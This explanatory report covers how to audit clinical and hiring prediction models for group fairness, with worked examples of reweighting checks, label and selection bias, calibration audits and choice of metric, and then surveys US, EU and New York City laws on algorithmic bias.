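Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether a particular difference between groups explains a gap in performance. Suppose there are 1,000 patients in each group, and 60% of group A and 20% of group B have high blood pressure. In both groups, a model is wrong about 20% of patients with high blood pressure and 5% of the others. Its overall error rate is therefore 14% in group A and 8% in group B. The check has three steps:

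1. Give every patient a weight equal to the chance that someone with their blood pressure belongs to group A. This is 600/800, or 0.75, for high blood pressure and 400/1,200, or 0.33, for the rest. The weighted population now has the same mix of blood pressures as group A.
2. Calculate the error rate in the weighted population, which is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5%, or 14%.
3. Subtract this from group A's actual error rate. The result is zero, so blood pressure explains the gap.

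If the model were wrong about 30% of group A's patients with high blood pressure, group A's error rate would be 20% and the weighted rate would be 18.5%. Blood pressure would not explain the remaining 1.5 percentage points.

A gap that passes this check can still come from an error in the model. Suppose a badly trained model overestimates the risk of everyone with high blood pressure. The error affects group A most because it has more such people, but the gap passes the check, since the model treats people with the same blood pressure alike. An auditor therefore also needs to check how well the model fits the data.

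Pfohl and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated patients, using 50,000 to train a model and 20,000 to test it in each setting. Giving the model each patient's group generally improved its predictions, except where the groups differed only in risk factors or where the rest of the record already indicated the group. True and false positive rates did not always show the improvement, because one often got better as the other got worse.

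They also used Californian census records to predict whether 950,197 working adults earned over $50,000 and whether 729,432 people on low incomes had public health insurance. The share earning over $50,000 ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people, and the share with public insurance ranged from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people. Adding race and ethnicity improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group. The other recorded characteristics did not generally explain the gaps in performance for insurance, but they explained more of the gaps for income. For one small group, the income scores were miscalibrated even when the model's inputs included people's group. Training a separate model for that group reduced the problem, which suggests that the shared model fitted the group poorly.

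### What comparisons within the data cannot reveal

All these comparisons treat the recorded outcome as correct, so they cannot reveal label bias. *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* gives the example of choosing patients for extra care by their predicted costs. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that recorded diagnoses depend partly on doctors' judgement and patients' access to care, so they can be biased too.

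Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, describe a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. Their data from a Swiss hospital did not record circulatory failure directly, so they defined it as low blood pressure combined with high lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. But neurological patients often get drugs that keep their blood pressure high, so their circulation could fail without meeting the definition. A model that perfectly predicted which patients would meet the definition would pass every comparison and still miss these patients. Finding the problem required knowledge of how doctors treat neurological patients.

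An auditor can at least calculate how much label bias it would take to overturn a result. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) applies this approach, called sensitivity analysis, to fairness measurements. In the hospital example, the recorded true positive rate is 80% in both groups. Suppose the hospital tolerates a gap of five points, and the model flags 10% of undiagnosed patients. Eight undiagnosed cases among the 900 group B patients recorded as healthy would reduce that group's true positive rate to 74.8% (80.8 out of 108), outside the tolerance. The hospital cannot tell from its records whether those eight cases exist without giving patients recorded as healthy a more reliable test.

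Sometimes an outcome is missing because nobody tested for it, and many developers count patients who never had a laboratory test as healthy. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias in AI*, compared testing rates in emergency visits at two US teaching hospitals. At the Boston hospital, 70% of white patients and 61% of Black patients had a full blood count. After the researchers matched patients by age, sex, complaint and urgency, the rates were 63.0% and 61.3%. The rates for blood cultures, which can detect serious infections, were 10.3% and 9.5%.

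These figures do not show which group received the right amount of testing. Black patients were also more likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage. But if doctors do miss more infections in Black patients, a model trained on the test results will underestimate their risk, and checking the model against those same results will appear to confirm its predictions. Chang and colleagues could not measure this effect because they lacked true diagnoses for the untested patients. The problem may also depend on the setting. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* found that Black patients discharged from emergency departments were less likely than white patients to have had relevant tests, but there was no such difference among inpatients.

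Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, and *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) discusses making some decisions at random as a remedy. A hospital could test one in 20, chosen at random, of the patients whom doctors would not have tested, and count each as 20 patients when estimating how many cases the doctors miss. The estimate would be unbiased but could vary a lot by chance, because each test result would count 20 times.

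Selection bias can also be invisible in the data. If a dataset leaves patients out because of their group or their recorded characteristics, the best group-aware model is still calibrated for everyone. If inclusion also depends on whether patients are sick, the model may be miscalibrated. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data include 80% of healthy patients in both groups, but only 50% of sick patients in one group and 25% in the other. For patients whose real risk is 50%, the risk in the data is 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model trained and tested on these data would look calibrated in both groups while underestimating risk, especially in the second. Sick patients might be missing because they went to another hospital or died before reaching one. An auditor could look for them in a regional disease registry or in death records.

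### How the clinical decision determines the measure

When a disease is more common in one group, Hoche and colleagues recommend a measure unaffected by differences in prevalence, such as the true positive rate. This rate is calculated only from sick patients, but prevalence can still affect it by changing the model's predictions. In the simulation above, the best group-aware model found 84% of sick patients in one group and 46% in the other because prevalence differed. The choice of measure has to depend on what happens to patients after the model gives its result.

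A sepsis alert, for instance, brings a nurse or doctor to the bedside. Roy and colleagues cite evidence that in septic shock, each hour's delay in effective treatment is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%. A missed case is therefore usually much worse than a false alarm, so they would compare the share of cases missed in each group at a fixed alarm rate. The alarm rate has to be fixed because a model that flags every patient never misses a case.

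For decisions about treatment, *net benefit* puts both kinds of mistake on one scale. If treatment is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above t,

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

Suppose t is 0.5, so one needless treatment cancels out one useful treatment. If the hospital treated everyone its original model flags, the net benefit would be (240 − 70)/1,000, or 0.170, in group A and (80 − 90)/1,000, or −0.010, in group B. The model satisfies equalized odds, but group B would be better off if the hospital treated nobody. Using the calibrated score from the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5 would raise the net benefit to 0.174 in group A and 0.018 in group B, but the flags would no longer satisfy equalized odds. Calibration matters for this kind of decision because a doctor who treats patients above a 50% risk needs to know which patients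 those are.

Net benefit cannot exceed a group's base rate, so comparing the raw figures between groups can mislead. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a hospital introduces a model, and improving net benefit for the group that benefits least. One way to do this is to use whichever model works best for each group. Research from 2022, described in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that adding a fairness requirement during training typically brought no greater net benefit, and recommended adjusting the thresholds afterwards instead.

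When places are scarce, a hospital must rank patients, and giving one group more places leaves fewer for the others. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who develops the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Auditors often calculate it separately for each group, although patients from all groups compete for the same places. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, tested an equation for predicting heart disease and strokes on 166,088 people. The AUC within each group, Hispanic and non-Hispanic, was 0.78. When the researchers also compared members of each group with everyone else, it was 0.710 for Hispanic people and 0.785 for non-Hispanic people. A version that accounted for how soon people fell ill reversed the order, with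 0.841 for Hispanic people and 0.775 for non-Hispanic people. An auditor should therefore choose the version before seeing the results.

Even a calibrated score can produce such gaps. If ties count as half, the hospital's calibrated score ranks a sick patient in group A above a healthy patient in group B 96% of the time, but a sick patient in group B above a healthy patient in group A only 84% of the time. This happens because more of group A's patients have high scores.

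### Should a model know a patient's race?

A group-aware model may predict better, but using race as an input is controversial. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* summarises the concerns on both sides. Critics object to judging individuals by the average for their group and fear that doctors will mistake a social category for a biological one. Others worry that leaving race out makes predictions less accurate, especially for minorities.

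Critics' leading examples include the estimation of kidney function. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* recounts that a standard calculation raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle. This made their kidneys look healthier and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. For instance, if a clinic referred patients with an estimate below 20, a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have an adjusted estimate of about 21 and would not be referred.

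Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, present a case for including race. They studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern US, 69% of them Black, and predicted who would develop bowel cancer within ten years. White participants with a recorded family history of the disease had 74% higher odds of developing it. Among Black participants, a recorded family history made no clear difference, probably in part because their family histories were less reliably recorded. A race-blind model counted "no family history" as equally strong evidence of lower risk for everyone, and so underestimated Black participants' risk.

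Adding race improved calibration for both groups. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, it also raised the share who were Black from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more Black people would have qualified for screening if that half had been offered it. But the model barely got better at ranking people by risk, with its AUC among Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

Race helped in this case because it compensated for a poorly recorded input. If the recorded outcome is biased, adding race can make matters worse. In a model that predicts the cost of care, for example, adding race could lower Black patients' scores further. Zink and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Before adding race, a developer therefore needs evidence that the recorded outcome is equally reliable for each group. Recording the missing information, such as a full family history, would be better still.

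### An audit of an intensive-care model

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) audited a model that uses data from the first six hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether a patient will die in hospital within 30 days. The audit tested the model on 9,806 patients at a Boston hospital and flagged any group whose average predicted risk differed from its death rate by more than two percentage points.

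| Group | Patients | Average predicted risk | Died | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,465 | 9.8% | 9.4% | +0.4 points |
| Black | 895 | 10.1% | 7.7% | +2.4 points |
| Hispanic | 348 | 8.8% | 8.1% | +0.7 points |
| Asian | 272 | 10.3% | 12.1% | −1.8 points |
| Other or unknown | 1,826 | 13.7% | 16.7% | −3.0 points |

The audit found that the model overestimated risk for Black patients and underestimated it for patients of other or unknown race. Comparing AUCs would not have revealed either problem, because the model ranked patients within these two groups slightly better than it ranked patients overall.

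Ismukhamedova and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the gaps. Allowing for ordinary sampling error, the first could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.2 points and the second from about 1.3 to 4.7. Both gaps are therefore probably real, but either could be two points or less. The audit also covered 18 groups without correcting for multiple tests, which is another reason for caution. It did not flag Asian patients, but this is weak evidence that the model estimates their risk accurately. There were only 272 of them, so the model might be underestimating their risk by nearly six points.

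The audit also does not show why the gaps arose. The model does not use race as an input, so the cause could be something related to race that its inputs don't capture. The gaps could also come from how the outcome was measured. The audit did not count deaths after discharge, so if Black patients more often went home to die, their recorded death rate would be too low and the model would overestimate their risk by less than the audit found. "Other or unknown" may not be a meaningful group. Its high death rate might partly reflect patients who were too ill to be asked about their race.

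The audit also flagged patients aged 80 and over, for whom the AUC was 0.853, compared with 0.897 overall. This is weaker evidence of a fault because age was the model's most important input, and it distinguishes patients less well when all of them are old. The group's average predicted risk was also within 0.3 points of its death rate.

Ismukhamedova and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model for the affected racial groups before use. That would make race an input, which raises the dispute described above, and it is unclear how a hospital should apply a correction for "unknown" race. A correction based on a group's average might also be too small for the patients at highest risk. In a related version of the model, the average gap for all patients was 0.5 points, but the model underestimated risk by 3 points in the tenth of patients with the highest scores.

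Either error could harm patients, depending on how doctors use the score. Overestimating a patient's risk could bring closer monitoring, but Roy and colleagues note that it could also lead to a premature conversation about the goals of care. Underestimating the risk could leave a deteriorating patient without enough attention.

### What a defensible claim contains

The audit supports some narrow positive claims. For instance, the average predicted risk was close to the actual death rate for both men and women, and both gaps are within two points even after allowing for sampling error. A complete statement of that result would include the following.

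| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The average of five trained networks, after the researchers' calibration step |
| Use | Estimating the risk of death in hospital within 30 days, from the first six hours of intensive care |
| Population | 9,806 adults on their first recorded intensive-care stay at one Boston hospital |
| Groups | 5,555 men and 4,251 women, as recorded |
| Metric | Average predicted risk minus the observed death rate |
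| Tolerance | Two percentage points in either direction |
| Result and uncertainty | −0.2 points for men (roughly −1.0 to 0.6) and 0.0 for women (roughly −0.9 to 1.0) |
| Not tested | Calibration by sex among high-risk patients or at other hospitals, combinations of sex with race or age, deaths after discharge, and effects on care |

The tolerance needs a clinical justification. Hoche and colleagues advise developers to consider whether a difference is statistically significant, how large it is, how many patients it affects and how serious the consequences are. An error of two points may matter little if nurses use the score to decide how often to check on a patient, but more if doctors use it to decide when to discuss ending treatment.

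## What do laws and standards require, and what does compliance attest?

Most legal rules on bias in AI require an organisation to look for bias and take reasonable steps against it. They seldom name a measure of fairness or set a level that a model has to reach. New York City's law on hiring tools does prescribe a ratio, which employers must publish, but it sets no minimum value for that ratio.

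### Intent and effect in discrimination law

Discrimination law mainly deals with two kinds of wrong. The first, which US lawyers call *disparate treatment*, is intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The second, *disparate impact*, occurs when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, although direct discrimination does not require proof of a motive.

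Suppose an employer rejects everyone who cannot lift 30 kilograms, which excludes more women than men. Under US employment law, the gap in pass rates is only the first step in a discrimination case. The employer can reply that the job requires heavy lifting, and the applicant can still win by showing that another test would serve the employer as well and exclude fewer women. The outcome therefore depends on facts about the job that pass rates don't measure.

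So neither legal concept matches a statistical criterion. Eva's hypothetical bank discriminated intentionally when it used postcodes to turn away Black applicants, even though its score was calibrated. A lender that sets a separate cutoff for each race to achieve equal opportunity treats applicants differently by race, which may be illegal. The 80% rule is only a rule of thumb that US agencies use to decide which hiring gaps deserve attention.

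On 23 July 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS (2026), announced the end of liability for unintended discriminatory effects, known as disparate impact, under its Title VI regulations. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The change took effect immediately and without public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. HHS still enforces the ban on intentional discrimination, but an unintended racial gap, like the one in the care-management score, no longer violates these regulations by itself.

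### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools, credit scores and many medical devices. The current rule on data, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers to examine their data for biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and then to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. The data must be "sufficiently representative", as free of errors as possible and suited to the place where people will use the system.

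Developers must also address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This requirement would have obliged the maker of the care-management score to consider whether cost represents need.

Article 10 does not specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap. The hospital's screening model could comply despite its 30-point gap in positive predictive value, as long as its developer had examined the data properly and taken measures that an assessor accepted as appropriate.

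These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore use an exempt model from 2027 for many years.

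How the Act applies to medical devices may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing them from most of the Act, as Hogan Lovells explains. The July regulation kept them in, but it lets the Commission limit duties that device law already covers equally well. The European Parliament is due to vote on simplifying the device rules in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

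Who checks compliance depends on the product. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers of hiring tools and credit scores assess their own compliance. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, has the developer verify its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process. Medical devices follow the procedure in device law, which for high-risk AI usually involves a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the developer planned and documented in advance do not.

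The July regulation also helps with missing data on group membership. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, but a new Article 4a allows it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Hospitals that use a system can also rely on Article 4a, though it does not oblige them to look for bias. An organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and may not let other parties access them. These safeguards could make it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the test a few years later.

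### "Reasonable efforts" in US hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health-care law of 2010, prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies it to "patient care decision support tools". McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* notes that this term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, so it includes paper flowcharts but not appointment-scheduling software.

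Hospitals must not discriminate through such tools. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also requires them to make continuing "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the rest remains in force, according to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026).

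The regulation specifies no metric, and a letter from HHS confirms that the regulation does not prescribe which steps a hospital must take. Lawyers advise hospitals to keep records. McDermott's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* lists options that include a checklist for each tool, policies to detect discriminatory effects, and staff training. A hospital must comply even if the tool's developer does not.

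Taken literally, the two additional duties do not cover some of the biases that researchers have found. They apply to tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, including the many clinical models that use age or sex. But a model that receives only an X-ray image might fall outside them, even if it misses illness more often in Black patients. The general ban would still apply, but Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear how HHS would now treat an unintended gap.

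HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the regulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) points out that civil rights enforcement relies largely on individual complaints, while harm from an algorithm often shows up only in statistics about many people. If a model wrongly labels a patient healthy, she has no way of knowing that it makes this mistake more often in her group.

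Hospitals may soon have to do more of the vetting of clinical AI themselves. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, argues that looser federal certification of health software saves developers money but forces hospitals to take on this work. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, offers hospital leaders a checklist to use before buying a tool and sample contract clauses for demanding information from vendors.

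### Device approval and voluntary standards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many clinical models as medical devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that developers test AI devices on data that represent the intended patients and report performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. The draft set no maximum performance gap between groups, and FDA guidance is not binding.

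Shabani and Rahimzadeh (2025), in *Introducing a Fairness Checkpoint for Data Quality and Evidence During Regulatory Review*, argue that device regulators do not explicitly consider fairness when they judge whether clinical evidence is good enough. Ethics committees examine how researchers collect data, but regulators rarely see those reviews. Shabani and Rahimzadeh propose adding a fairness check to the approval process.

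Technical standards give more detail but mostly leave the choice of metric open. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 report from two international standards bodies, describes several measures, including demographic parity and equalized odds, without requiring any of them. IEEE 7003, a standard from an engineers' association, sets out a process for identifying and documenting bias throughout a system's life. EU law presumes that a developer who follows an officially recognised standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. The committees that write those standards will therefore strongly influence what "appropriate measures" means. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the committees were still working on the standards in 2026.

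An international group published the STANDING Together recommendations for health datasets in 2024. Under these recommendations, dataset creators should document whom a dataset includes, whom it leaves out and how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, and developers who use it should identify groups at risk of harm and check how the model performs for them. A developer who follows the recommendations gives an auditor a much better chance of spotting selection bias or label bias, but the model may still have either.

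### New York City's mandated ratio

Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers employers in New York City that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and they must publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products.

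The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. This *impact ratio* is the ratio version of demographic parity. Auditors calculate it by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 complies with Local Law 144 once it publishes the figure and gives the required notices, but it may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

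Most published audits report ratios that would pass the 80% rule, but the true ratio can be lower when data are missing. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 100 of 400 women, for a ratio of 0.83. The auditor excludes another 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If they are 100 men, of whom the tool selected 50, and 100 women, of whom it selected none, the real selection rates are 34% for men and 20% for women, and the ratio is 0.59.

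*Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers avoided the tools altogether.

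The city has struggled to enforce the law. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one, a figure that *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) repeats. The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

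### What a compliant organisation can say

The table gives a statement that compliance with each rule would support and a stronger one that it would not.

| Rule | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, hiring tool (from December 2027) | "We examined our data for bias, took measures we judged appropriate and assessed our own compliance." | "An independent body found our tool fair." |
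| EU AI Act, medical device assessed by a notified body (from August 2028) | "A notified body assessed our device against the Act's requirements, including those on data." | "Our device is equally accurate for every group." |
| Section 1557 | "We identified the tools that use protected characteristics and made reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination." | "HHS has certified our tools as unbiased." |
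| FDA authorisation | "The FDA authorised this device for this use." | "The FDA found no differences between groups." |
| Local Law 144 | "An independent auditor calculated these impact ratios from these data." | "Our tool passed a fairness test." |

### Should the law name a metric?

A fixed metric can do harm when it does not fit the decision. The hospital's screening model has an impact ratio of 0.55. To raise it to 0.8 without changing the flags in group A, the hospital would have to flag another 78 patients in group B. Only 20 sick patients in that group remain unflagged, so at least 58 healthy people would get a needless follow-up test. The hospital could instead flag fewer people in group A, but it would miss at least 28 sick patients it now finds, even if it eliminated every false alarm in that group.

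Flexible duties avoid that problem but let the developer choose the measure, perhaps after seeing the results. They also make organisations hard to compare, because two hospitals can both make "reasonable efforts" with very different results for patients, and neither has to publish a number. By contrast, anyone who finds a New York audit can see the ratio and question it.

Many of the problems with the city's law came from weak enforcement and from letting employers decide whether it applied to them. A flexible duty would have the same problems, so the city's experience does not settle the argument.

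Lawmakers could also require developers to publish the four counts in each group's confusion table, so that readers could calculate several measures. That would be hard for employers, who never learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. The impact ratio is more practical to mandate because it needs no data on outcomes.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to cover who controls the system, who is harmed by its errors and whether people can challenge its decisions, as well as metrics and the choice of target. The AI Act already requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to identify the groups affected and arrange for redress, but it only encourages them to involve those groups. Ragnedda and Ruiu would make that involvement mandatory for important public uses.
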